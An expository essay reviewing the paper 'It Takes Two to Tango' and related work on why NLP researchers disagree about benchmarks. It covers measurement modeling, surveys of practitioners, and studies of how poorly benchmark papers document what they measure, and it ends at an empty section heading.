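# Arjun Subramonian and colleagues on how NLP tasks are defined and how performance on them is measured

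## Two sources of disagreement about a benchmark

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to handle human language, for example by translating it, summarizing it, or answering questions about it. Researchers track progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed tests that let them compare models by score. They often argue about these tests. One group publishes a benchmark, others report that it is too easy or full of mistakes, and someone soon builds a replacement.

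*It Takes Two to Tango* tries to explain these arguments. Arjun Subramonian, of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote it with Xingdi Yuan, Hal Daumé III and Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft Research, and it appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2023. Earlier critics had catalogued the faults of particular benchmarks. Subramonian and colleagues asked why competent people disagree about the same benchmark, and they give two reasons. The critic and the creator may understand the task differently, or they may agree on what the task is but the critic thinks the benchmark measures it badly. The evidence comes from a survey of 46 practitioners and a comparison of benchmark creators' stated aims.

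### Benchmarks, tasks and measurement

Subramonian and colleagues use "benchmark" to mean a combination of a format, a scoring metric and a dataset with accepted answers. A benchmark tests one task, so a suite of several tests does not count as a single benchmark.

"Task" is the more ambiguous term. It can mean a format (the inputs and expected outputs), the underlying skill, or both. In extractive summarization, a model copies the most important stretches of a text, while in abstractive summarization it may write new sentences. The formats differ, but both require the skill of picking out the main points. Tasks also overlap. Many researchers treat the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with hard-to-resolve pronouns, as a test of commonsense reasoning, but it also tests coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same thing. Subramonian and colleagues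 take as tasks whatever the field already treats as categories, without trying to resolve the ambiguity or overlap.

Their tools come from measurement modeling, the social-science practice of inferring something unobservable from observable data and stating the assumptions made on the way. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, introduce it with a case that barely needs it. A person has a height h, and each reading ĥₙ from a ruler differs from it by some error:

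ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If the errors are small and centre on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height, h, though someone still has to decide whether shoes count. If the readings come from dating profiles, the errors don't centre on zero, because both men and women overstate their height, men by more. Socioeconomic status is much harder to measure because no instrument measures it directly. A researcher might use income as a stand-in and, in the simplest version, assume that status equals income. That assumption is wrong for an artist who has a fortune but earns little.

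Socioeconomic status is a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. A conceptualization of a construct is what someone takes it to be before measuring anything. An operationalization is the set of choices that turn this idea into a measurement.

The same vocabulary fits benchmarks. Researchers can observe a model's accuracy on 20,000 test items, but they have to infer its "language understanding" from that accuracy, which requires an assumption much like the one about income. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, had already examined four stereotyping benchmarks in this way, asking separately what each was supposed to measure and how well it did so. Their title comes from an item labelled "race" that opens with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon. In the samples they checked, between 0% and 58% of items were free of the pitfalls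 they had listed, depending on the benchmark and the type of item. The 2023 paper, which shares an author with that study, extends the approach from stereotyping to the field's ordinary tasks.

### What people can disagree about in a task

Natural language inference (NLI) is less simple than it looks. The input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the output is one of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" means the premise rules it out, and "neutral" means neither holds. Two widely used benchmarks are SNLI, which a Stanford team released in 2015, and MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017).

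To build MNLI, Williams and colleagues showed crowdworkers a sentence from an existing text and had them write three more, one definitely correct given the first, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. For the development and test sets, four other workers labelled each pair, and the majority label among the five, counting the writer's own, became the gold label, the answer scored as correct. In one pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The gold label is neutral, though one worker chose entailment.

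Subramonian and colleagues write τ for a task and B for a benchmark that measures performance on it. People may hold different views of τ on several points:

- **C**, the capabilities they assume the task needs. Williams and colleagues expect an NLI model to cope with tense, belief and ambiguity, among other things. C can also include coping with different genres of text.
- **y**, the correct outputs. In NLI these are the labels. In translation or summarization many different outputs may be adequate, and people disagree about which are.
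- **M** and **¬M**, the acceptable and unacceptable methods of getting to a correct output. Researchers who complain that models exploit accidental patterns in a dataset are placing such tricks in ¬M.
- **E**, the essentially contested constructs bound up with the task. These are constructs whose importance people generally accept while they go on disagreeing about what the construct consists of. The idea comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, and "language understanding" is the obvious case in NLI.

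These components depend on each other. Listing the capabilities requires some view of which outputs are correct, and an acceptable method often consists of using one of the capabilities. Practitioners also don't define the components in a fixed order. Some start with an application and ask what its users need, while others start with a capability that interests them as linguists and devise a task that requires it.

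### Disputes about the task

People have a conceptualization disagreement when they differ on any of these components. Someone whose view of C or y differs from that of B's creators will find that B leaves out something important or rewards the wrong thing, however carefully the creators built it.

The paper's lead example is the complaint that led to MNLI. Williams and colleagues faulted SNLI because all its premises came from one genre, image captions. Captions describe concrete scenes, so SNLI contained hardly any reasoning about time, belief or what ought to happen. Subramonian and colleagues interpret this as a disagreement about C, since the MNLI team took NLI to include handling many genres.

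An MNLI test item shows a disagreement over y. The premise is "Isn't a woman's body her most personal property?" and the hypothesis is "Isn't a woman's body sacred property?" Three of the five annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral. The gold label is therefore entailment, and a model that outputs "neutral" is marked wrong. Subramonian and colleagues trace the disagreement to the task, since it is unclear whether a question can entail or be entailed. In a footnote, they attribute to Williams and colleagues the view that a question entails the set of its possible answers, but add that the paper by Williams and colleagues does not state it. The votes alone cannot confirm this explanation, because the two annotators who chose neutral may have had no trouble with questions and simply thought that "personal" does not imply "sacred". "Neutral" is a defensible answer on either explanation.

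In MNLI, all five labels agreed on only 58.2% of the validated pairs, so about 42% had at least one dissenting label. Some of those dissents must be mistakes, so 42% is an upper limit on the share of pairs with reasonable disagreement. The 42% includes the 1.8% of all validated pairs in which no label won a majority, and Williams and colleagues advise leaving those pairs out of standard evaluations.

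More careful labelling would not settle a dispute of this kind. Jacobs and Wallach make the point with COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind it replied that among defendants rated high-risk, Black and white defendants were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements can be true, and when the two groups reoffend at different rates, no such system can make both measures equal across the groups. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the journalists and the company were working from different ideas of fairness, though they seemed to be arguing about statistics.

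### Disputes about the test

Subramonian and colleagues define an operationalization disagreement among practitioners who share the creators' conceptualization of the task. If these practitioners still disagree about whether benchmark B is good, they must disagree about its format, dataset or metric. For example, people who agree that a translation metric should track human judgment can disagree about whether a given metric does.

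NLI is a cleaner example. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models trained on MNLI relied on surface cues, chiefly the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Their test set, HANS, includes pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" contains every word of "The presidents saw the tourists" but does not entail it. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, but between 4% and 16% on pairs where it gives the wrong one, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

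When McCoy and colleagues added examples of every HANS category to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. BERT could therefore learn to do without the shortcut, but training on MNLI had not made it do so. (Subramonian and colleagues describe the failing models as having already saturated the NLI tests in SuperGLUE, a benchmark suite, which is slightly inaccurate because McCoy and colleagues ran their tests before SuperGLUE came out.) The scores don't indicate how current models would perform, but they show that a model can score high on a benchmark and still fail at something basic.

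Here the two sides plausibly agree about the task. Williams and colleagues chose NLI because success at it was supposed to require a thorough representation of what sentences mean, so they would be very unlikely to defend word-matching. Both sides would therefore put word-matching in ¬M, and they still disagree about whether the test can detect it.

Subramonian and colleagues sort such complaints by the kind of validity at stake. Construct validity, the umbrella term, is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct it is said to measure. They use these kinds:

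| Kind of validity | Meaning | A threat to it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The operationalization covers the whole substance of the construct | An NLI dataset with one genre, for someone who thinks NLI spans many |
| Face | The data and scores look plausible on inspection | Wrong or missing answers in question-answering datasets |
| Substantive | The test includes all the evidence relevant to the construct, and only that | Question answering tested only through multiple choice |
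| Discriminant | The score is free of things the test was not meant to measure | High NLI scores from word overlap |
| Convergent | The score agrees with other accepted measurements of the same construct | Automatic translation scores that diverge from human ratings |
| Consequential | Using the scores has acceptable effects on people | Sentiment tests that impose one culture's idea of emotion |

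Subramonian and colleagues relate conceptualization disagreements to content validity and use the other kinds of validity to classify operationalization disagreements. They took the list of kinds from Jacobs and Wallach and shortened it. The most regrettable omission is predictive validity, the degree to which scores predict relevant facts outside the test, because someone choosing a model for a job would want to know this.

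### How a benchmark can change its task

A benchmark can also change how researchers conceptualize a task. SQuAD, a 2016 dataset of more than 100,000 questions, pairs each question with a passage that contains the answer. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that it changed what researchers meant by question answering, from open-ended information retrieval, where a system must search for the answer, to reading comprehension.

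The paper qualifies this claim with "arguably" and cites only SQuAD itself in support, so it is best read as a plausible account of the field's history. If it is right, it weakens a common defence of established benchmarks, which is that researchers find them faithful to their tasks. Researchers' agreement is poor evidence of validity when they learned what the task was from the benchmark. It would also mean that a benchmark can lose validity without anyone altering it, because people's idea of the task has changed.

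### How firm the distinction is

Subramonian and colleagues reject attributing every complaint about a benchmark to its creators' carelessness, but they do not claim that every complaint is really a dispute about the task. A mistranslated reference sentence, for example, is a mistake under any view of translation.

Subramonian and colleagues raise a harder objection themselves, in an appendix. An operationalization disagreement requires a group of people who conceive of the task in the same way, and nobody can verify that such a group exists. If every practitioner has a slightly different conception of τ, the group shrinks to one person and every dispute becomes a dispute about the task. In response, they cite a 2018 paper by Jennimaria Palomaki and colleagues, which argues that subjective tasks allow a range of acceptable variation and that some annotations still fall outside it. This answers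 the objection for flagrant cases but doesn't help much with those in the middle, including Subramonian and colleagues' own lead example.

SNLI's creators also wanted breadth, and Subramonian and colleagues quote them as offering SNLI for the evaluation of "domain-general approaches". If both teams thought NLI should span genres, then they agreed on the task, and the complaint that image captions represent it poorly concerns operationalization. Samuel Bowman led the SNLI paper and co-wrote the MNLI one, which also suggests that the teams agreed. He may have changed his mind in between, which the taxonomy allows for, but Williams and colleagues present the single genre as a limitation of the corpus, and they modelled their own collection method closely on SNLI's. The operational reading seems at least as good as the one Subramonian and colleagues give.

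The contrast that Subramonian and colleagues draw with earlier work is also somewhat too sharp. They say that two papers from 2021, one of them Schlangen's *Targeting the Benchmark*, assume that people generally understand tasks clearly and in the same way. Schlangen spells out the usually implicit reasoning behind proposing a benchmark, which is that doing well at a task requires capabilities that competent speakers have, so a model of the task is a step towards a model of language competence. But he does not take clarity for granted. He warns that a task must be defined well enough to pose an unambiguous challenge, cites evidence that annotators of entailment can disagree without anyone being at fault, and complains that researchers rarely spell out how tasks and capabilities connect. Still, Schlangen treats ambiguity as a defect to remove before measuring, whereas Subramonian and colleagues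 add the possibility that two researchers can reasonably hold different conceptions of a task.

Their reading of the other paper, by Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, has some support. Gautam (2025), in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP*, describes a university seminar that uses *It Takes Two to Tango* to explain conceptualization, and quotes Bowman and Dahl's objection that current practices "obscure the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure". This wording seems to assume that "we" already know which abilities we want to measure, though one phrase is weak evidence for what Bowman and Dahl assumed throughout their paper.

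A later paper, again with Blodgett among its authors, gives the distinction more structure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate four levels:

1. The background concept is the whole spread of meanings that people attach to a term.
2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that someone can observe.
3. The measurement instruments are the procedures and materials that produce the numbers, such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules.
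4. The measurements are the numbers themselves.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, illustrate the scheme with mathematical ability. A software engineer may care about accuracy in one application, while a cognitive scientist may care about resemblance to human thinking. Both meanings belong to the background concept, so a benchmark creator has to choose a definition for a stated purpose before designing the test.

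Subramonian and colleagues' term "conceptualization" covers the first two levels. Separating them makes the blurry line easier to work with, because the two parties can then check a written definition. Wallach and colleagues describe this check under convergent validity. When two instruments give different results, the fault is operational if both rest on the same systematized concept, but the difference could come from either source if they rest on different ones. For the question about a woman's body, a first step would be to write down whether questions can entail anything and have new annotators label the pair under that rule. If they no longer split, the missing definition would be the likely cause of the original disagreement.

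The refinement also calls part of the 2023 scheme into question. Wallach and colleagues hold that every kind of validity can inform both conceptual and operational debates, so knowing which kind is under threat does not show whether a disagreement is conceptual or operational. They also treat the choice of population (the body of material from which the test data come) as a decision traditionally outside the four levels. The complaint about SNLI's genre may concern this choice.

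Few disputes reach the point where such a check is possible. Wallach and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers often appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet gives only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who wrote its items had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as one.

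## What surveyed researchers said about their tasks and benchmarks

Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 46 practitioners to learn whether researchers share an idea of each task. They asked how well defined each task was instead of collecting people's own definitions, because they judged it infeasible to compare definitions quantitatively. Most doubts about the survey come from this use of perceived clarity as a stand-in for agreement.

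### Who answered and what they rated

The survey was an online form that took 20 to 25 minutes. Four industry practitioners tried out a draft. The team then advertised it on Twitter, in Slack workspaces for NLP, through affinity groups such as Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, and inside one tech company, and asked people to pass it on. They had planned for about 100 participants. After they removed spam, 46 responses remained: 32 from academic researchers, 10 from industry researchers, 7 from other industry practitioners and 6 from people working on deployed systems. (The numbers add up to 55 because some people ticked more than one role.)

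The survey covered eight tasks: natural language inference, question answering, summarization, machine translation, coreference resolution, sentiment analysis (identifying the opinions and feelings in a text), named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations) and dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence modify which). Subramonian and colleagues chose them because, after a quick look at the literature, they expected the tasks to differ in clarity and in the quality of their benchmarks. Some of the variation between the tasks therefore comes from how they were selected, and the survey can't be used to estimate how much NLP tasks vary in general.

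Participants began by rating how well current models performed on each task. The team put this question first so that the more critical questions would not sway the answers. Then, for each task they knew, participants read a one-sentence definition and gave ratings from 1 to 6 for:

- how well defined the task is
- how well its common formats capture the underlying skill
- how well its common metrics capture performance
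- the quality of its common datasets
- how close current models are to learning the skill.

The surveyed researchers rated each task's benchmarks as a group rather than individually, so a low rating for NLI datasets could reflect dissatisfaction with SNLI, MNLI or another dataset.

On the definition scale, a 6 meant that the task's objective was "clearly and consistently articulated and understood by the NLP community", and a 1 meant that it was "understood differently from person to person in the community". This wording combines how clearly the objective is stated with how consistently researchers understand it, so someone who thinks that NLI has a clear official definition that many researchers ignore has no obvious number to pick. Showing respondents a one-sentence definition may also have raised the ratings by making a task look better defined, and no comparison group rated the tasks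 without one.

### The ratings

No task received a 6 from every researcher. NLI and sentiment analysis looked least settled, with ratings from 2 to 6, while coreference resolution and machine translation looked better defined. Coreference may be less settled than it looked, because researchers differ over what counts as the same thing. Most of the other values appear only in plots.

Participants tended to give better ratings to the formats, datasets and metrics of tasks they considered clearer, though the association is weak, especially for metrics. The main exceptions are translation and summarization, which participants thought fairly clear but whose metrics they rated low. The paper's text at one point describes a positive association with "contestedness", which would mean the opposite, but the plots have clarity on the axis.

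Subramonian and colleagues take the positive association as a sign that people disagree about tasks, and its weakness as a sign that they also disagree about measurement, the two kinds of disagreement in their taxonomy. The second inference is doubtful in general, because rough ratings of eight tasks by 46 people could produce a weak association whatever the cause. The translation ratings are better evidence, because if people think a task is clear and still distrust its metrics, confusion about the task is probably not the reason. But even these low ratings don't necessarily show disagreement. Participants could all agree that translation metrics track human judgment badly, and studies of those metrics give them good reason to think so.

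Surveyed researchers also tended to perceive more progress on tasks they found clearer and on tasks whose benchmarks they rated higher. Clear definitions may make progress easier, or a task may start to look well defined once models do well at it. The progress ratings describe models available before the paper appeared in July 2023, so they are out of date.

### What the ratings can support

None of the eight tasks got a 6 from everyone, but this is weak evidence that they are poorly defined. A single 5 is enough to prevent a unanimous 6, and dozens of researchers would rarely agree on the top mark for any item in a list of eight. It is more informative that few judgments fell below 4, as the paper's limitations section acknowledges. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 6 is 3.5, so participants mostly leaned towards the favourable end. The abstract concludes that tasks are "generally not clearly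 and consistently conceptualized", a conclusion that also draws on the authors' reading of benchmark papers. On the ratings alone, it would be at least as fair to say that most participants found most of the tasks reasonably well defined.

The authors also acknowledge that respondents may merge the two judgments. Someone who likes working on dependency parsing may give high marks to its definition, datasets and metrics alike, which would produce a positive association even if clarity had no effect on benchmark quality. The authors also have to assume that participants did not rate tasks by their age, popularity or reputation. Free-text comments might have helped separate these explanations, but most participants left the comment boxes empty.

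The sample leans towards academics and English speakers, and probably towards people in the United States, although the team collected no demographic data for privacy reasons. Subramonian and colleagues reply that even this skewed sample showed weak agreement on how tasks are conceptualized. However, the survey measured each respondent's impression of how far the field agrees, rather than agreement among the respondents. The reply would be a good one if the survey had measured the respondents' own agreement, because a narrow group should agree more than a broad one.

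Researchers can misjudge how much they agree on what a task means. One participant rated NLI a 2, close to saying that everyone understands it differently, and another rated it a 6, meaning that the whole community understands it in the same way. Unless they used the scale very differently, at least one of them is badly wrong about the community. The spread of ratings is therefore decent evidence that researchers don't know how much they agree, but much weaker evidence of how much they actually agree.

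### A survey that asked for definitions

A smaller survey did ask for definitions. In *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling*, Subramonian, Williams and colleagues (2023) asked 18 people who work on machine learning for graphs to define the term "expressive power".

A graph here is a network of nodes joined by edges, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A graph neural network turns a graph into a list of numbers, called its representation, and another component uses this to make a prediction, such as one about the molecule's properties. Expressive power is, roughly, how well a network's design can tell different graphs apart. If a design always gives two molecules the same representation, no model built on it can make different predictions for them.

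Researchers usually measure expressive power by comparison with the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a procedure from 1968 for detecting that two graphs differ. In its simplest version, it works like this:

1. Give every node a starting colour, based on its features if it has any.
2. Give each node a new colour that depends on its old colour and the colours of its neighbours.
3. Repeat until further rounds separate no more nodes.
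4. Count how many nodes have each colour. If the counts differ between the two graphs, the graphs are certainly different. If they match, the test is inconclusive.

A design is more expressive the more pairs of graphs it can tell apart, compared with the test. This measure ignores how similar the graphs are, so a design could tell every pair apart and still give very different representations to two molecules that differ by a single bond. Some researchers also want an expressive network to give similar graphs proportionately similar representations, a property called isometry.

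Of the 18 participants, 14 had experience proving results about expressive power and 17 had experience testing graph neural networks. They first defined expressive power in their own words. Thirteen described the ability to tell apart graphs with different structures, and six described the ability to approximate any function on graphs, so at least one person must have given both. On a scale from 1 to 6, they then rated the term's clarity at 4.111 on average and its consistency across the field at 3.722.

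Respondents then saw six statements and ticked all those that described their own conception of expressive power. Ten ticked the one about isometry and eight did not. They also differed over whether expressive power depends on the parameters a network has learned or on the data for a particular task. Subramonian and colleagues remark that, from the earlier answers, the term would have seemed hardly contested.

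The paper reports that eight participants said expressive power does not involve isometry, but they only left a box empty. Some may have considered isometry desirable but not essential, or read the statement that similar graphs "can be mapped" to similar representations as a remark about what is possible. The sample is also very small. The authors calculate that 18 people are enough for a margin of error of 20 percentage points if the population is 70, but such calculations assume a random sample, which this was not. The result is good evidence that both views exist among specialists, but very weak evidence of which is more common.

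Participants split almost evenly on a basic property while rating consistency at 3.722 on average, which casts doubt on clarity ratings as a measure of agreement. The low end of the consistency scale had almost the same wording as the low end of the scale in the NLP survey. The average was barely above the midpoint, so participants did suspect some inconsistency, but the ratings didn't show where it lay. The definitions didn't show it either, since 13 of the 18 were much alike. The split appeared only when the researchers asked participants about a specific property.

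A survey that collected definitions of NLP tasks might also have missed a good deal, because two people can give the same definition of NLI and still label a pair differently when the premise is a question. A survey would have to include such cases to find these differences. The survey of 46 researchers included none, so its mostly favourable ratings don't rule out similar disagreements in any of the eight tasks.

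The graph study also compared one opinion about measurement with a direct check. Participants who knew the Weisfeiler-Leman test thought its simplest version was enough to solve common graph tasks only "sometimes", rating it 3.067 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. Subramonian and colleagues ran that version on nine popular benchmarks and calculated the best accuracy anyone could reach from its colours alone, by giving all items with matching colours their most common label. This accuracy was above 99% on seven benchmarks and about 89% and 63% on the other two, where even a perfect test would have done no better because the datasets contain identical graphs with conflicting labels. The participants were not necessarily wrong, since they were asked about tasks, and a benchmark may be easier than its task. Still, experts' impressions of a measurement are a poor substitute for checking it, and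 the NLP survey did not include such a check.

### How well researchers know each other's views

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 327 recently published NLP researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether respondents agreed with various statements and what share of their peers would agree. 88% agreed that the field focuses too much on optimizing benchmark performance, but the average guess was 65%. Part of the gap arises because guesses can't exceed 100%, so when the true figure is 88%, wrong guesses can be much further below it than above it, which lowers the average. But 23 points is a large gap, and it means that many critics of the focus on benchmarks underestimated how many of their peers agreed with them.

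On other questions, the guesses were very accurate. For example, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in some non-trivial sense understand language, and the average guess was 49%. Michael and colleagues had deliberately left "understand" undefined. Researchers seem to know about controversies that people argue over in public, and the definition of a task like named-entity recognition is rarely debated that way. Confidence did not predict accuracy. The few participants who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, about 21 points, though the differences between groups were small.

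Those questions concern opinions, but people probably also overestimate how much they agree on the meanings of words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) used similarity ratings and judgments about features to estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinct variants of meaning in the population. People tended to believe, wrongly, that others shared their meaning. Researchers might agree more on technical terms because they can look up definitions, but publishing a definition doesn't guarantee common usage. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 people from industry and academia treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable, while the others distinguished them.

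People can also underestimate how much others agree with them. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. Participants chose which of ten briefly defined criteria were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". Of these participants, 86% chose generalization, and 83% each chose adaptability and reasoning, with no significant differences between research areas. Yet only about 45% believed that more of their peers would agree than disagree with their notion of intelligence, while 35% were unsure and 20% thought they were in the minority. If perceived agreement can be too low for "intelligence" and too high for common nouns, no simple correction would turn the clarity ratings of NLP tasks into estimates of real agreement.

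Participants may agree less about "intelligence" than the results suggest. Each of the three percentages covers a single criterion, so as few as 52% of participants could have ticked all three. Ticking a box is also easier than giving a definition, and many people abandoned the survey after the background questions, just as the questions about intelligence began. Højer and colleagues add that "reasoning" has no clear definition either, so the people who ticked it may have meant different things.

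## What benchmark papers say they test and what they should document

To supplement their survey of researchers' impressions, Subramonian and colleagues examined what benchmark creators had written. For each of the eight tasks, they read the papers that introduced the two to four benchmarks survey participants had named most often, about 20 papers in all. They noted every capability the creators claimed to test beyond performing the task itself, and grouped the claims under headings such as "understand language" and "handle various domains". They developed the headings as they read, a method called open coding.

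Their work is a qualitative reading, although they call it a meta-analysis, a term that usually means statistically pooling results from many studies. They don't report how many people did the coding or how often the coders agreed.

Subramonian and colleagues conclude that the stated capabilities overlap within each task but often vary between benchmarks, and they take the variation as a sign that researchers understand the tasks differently. Their own lists don't quite fit this description, because no capability appears under more than one benchmark in coreference resolution, named-entity recognition or dependency parsing.

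### Two summarization benchmarks

CNN/Daily Mail and XSum both pair news articles with short summaries. In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) made CNN/Daily Mail from a question-answering dataset whose creators had turned the bullet points accompanying news stories into fill-in-the-blank questions. Nallapati and colleagues restored the bullets and joined them into summaries of about 53 words. In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles, using each article's introductory sentence as the summary of the rest.

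According to Subramonian and colleagues, the XSum and CNN/Daily Mail papers both claim to test language understanding. By their account, only the XSum paper also claims to test the generation of novel language, linguistic phenomena and various domains, and only the CNN/Daily Mail paper claims to test knowledge from outside the benchmark.

Some of this coding looks wrong. The evidence for outside knowledge is a remark by Nallapati and colleagues that an abstractive summary may use "vocabulary unseen in the source document". A system can use new words without knowing any new facts, so the remark belongs with the novel language listed for XSum. The evidence for understanding is a comment that models still struggled with the meaning of complex sentences, but it concerned output on another dataset, Gigaword. XSum is listed as covering various domains, and its articles do range from politics to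 sport, but Narayan and colleagues also write that "XSum is not diverse", because it has one news outlet and one style of summary. With the remark about vocabulary reclassified, the two papers agree about new wording and no longer differ over outside knowledge.

Narayan and colleagues complain that existing datasets favour systems that copy sentences. To show this, they used the opening of each article as its summary and scored it with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference summary. When ROUGE counted single words, these openings scored about 41 out of 100 on Daily Mail articles and 29 on CNN articles, but only 16 on their own dataset, XSum. Part of the gap arises because XSum uses each article's original first sentence as the reference summary, so they couldn't copy it, and they copied only one sentence there instead of three or four. But XSum summaries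 also contain more new words, with about 36% of their distinct words not occurring in the article, compared with 17% for CNN and Daily Mail.

Nallapati and colleagues wanted abstractive summaries and observed that people tend to paraphrase a story in their own words. Narayan and colleagues likewise call abstractive approaches "more faithful to the actual summarization task". If both teams had the same kind of summary in mind, they disagree about operationalization rather than the task itself, because their dispute is about whether the CNN/Daily Mail data require abstractive summaries. Narayan and colleagues also present one-sentence summarization as a new task, so they may not have meant XSum as a rival account of the old one.

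### Two coreference benchmarks

The coreference benchmarks seem to differ more from each other. In a Winograd sentence such as "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a system has to work out what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". "The Winograd Schema Challenge" claims that such items require thinking and background knowledge. OntoNotes is a collection of news, conversations, web text and other material in which experts marked the expressions that refer to the same thing, and its creators stress how many genres it covers.

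However, "thinking" and "many genres" are hardly competing accounts of coreference. Subramonian and colleagues also use the quotation about genres for named-entity recognition, because OntoNotes has annotations for both tasks. The quotation describes the whole collection, so readers can learn little from it about what the OntoNotes creators took coreference to involve.

Disagreement over what counts as the same entity is better evidence. Someone who compares New York in the 1970s with New York today could be describing one thing or two. Subramonian and colleagues point out that OntoNotes doesn't capture such near-identity, and they cite earlier work complaining that nobody had adequately defined identity for this task. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Olteanu and colleagues, 2023) examines seven English-language datasets and finds that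 they differ in how they define and operationalize coreference. To make one of the seven, OntoGUM, researchers converted an existing dataset to the OntoNotes guidelines, which would have been unnecessary if the two datasets' guidelines had agreed. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) describes "multiple, competing definitions of coreference" and adds that benchmarks rank models differently.

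These differences in guidelines are more informative than lists of capabilities. A benchmark can test both background knowledge and many genres, but if two sets of guidelines differ on whether to link two expressions, no output can be correct under both.

Survey participants nevertheless rated coreference as relatively well defined. Both results can be right if they concern different things. Before rating the task, participants read that a model must "identify expressions that refer to the same entity", a definition for which Subramonian and colleagues cite a shared task based on OntoNotes. A reader can find this definition clear without considering what "same" means. The Winograd challenge may also have had less effect on the ratings than on the reading of papers, since many researchers class it as commonsense reasoning. Participants could have named it as a coreference benchmark and still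 been thinking of datasets like OntoNotes when they rated the task.

### What differing claims can show

Benchmark papers would make different claims even if their writers agreed about the task. A team has to explain why the field needs another benchmark, so it emphasizes what is new. Teams may also divide the work between them. For translation, Subramonian and colleagues quote the Europarl paper on the difficulty of languages with rich morphology and the WMT-2007 paper on fluency and adequacy. This difference doesn't imply that Europarl's creator thinks translations need not be fluent. Showing a disagreement would require finding a team that rejects something another team asserts, and the coding didn't look for this.

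Subramonian and colleagues assume that the capabilities a paper states are generally the main ones its authors had in mind, but acknowledge that authors may leave some out because of space limits or reviewing incentives. They also note that some datasets only became benchmarks later. The creators of the Penn Treebank, one of the two parsing benchmarks, did not intend it for evaluating models, so their paper is an unlikely place to find what it tests.

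The reading is therefore weak evidence that benchmark creators disagree about tasks. It is much better evidence that they don't fully explain in their papers what they mean to test, which is enough to justify asking for better documentation.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied documentation on a much larger scale in *Measuring what Matters*. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and NLP conferences to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened the titles and abstracts and kept 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark for large language models. For each benchmark, the reviewers answered questions about what it was supposed to measure, how it did so and what its creators claimed.

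The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined the construct they meant to measure. They judged 47.8% of these definitions contested, meaning that the construct, such as "harmlessness", has no widely accepted definition. So only about 41% of the benchmarks came with a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

The review extends the concern about documentation from eight mostly long-standing tasks to broad constructs such as reasoning and alignment. It doesn't show that any two teams understood a construct differently, because the reviewers assessed each paper separately. Bean and colleagues also point out that the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

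The main figures depend heavily on the reviewers' judgment. To check this, Bean and colleagues had two people review each of 46 papers and measured their agreement with a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers gave the same answer, and k is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than if they had picked answers at random. The average over 30 questions was .524, which is moderate, but it hides large differences:

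| Question | Reviewers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the benchmark publicly available? | 95% | .939 |
| Does the paper give a human baseline? | 80% | .610 |
| Is the definition contested? | 49% | .317 |
| Do the creators assess the benchmark's validity? | 54% | .305 |
| Does the paper define what it measures? | 54% | .073 |

The reviewers agreed on whether a paper contained a definition only slightly more often than two people tossing coins would. If each had answered "yes" at random 78.2% of the time, they would have agreed on about 66% of papers, which is more than they did. The 78.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how many papers define their constructs, and the 47.8% is not much more reliable. Perhaps the question was badly worded, or perhaps many papers describe their construct so loosely that experts can't tell whether they have defined it. The second explanation would support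 the call for better documentation, but the agreement figures don't show which is right.

### Questions for benchmark creators

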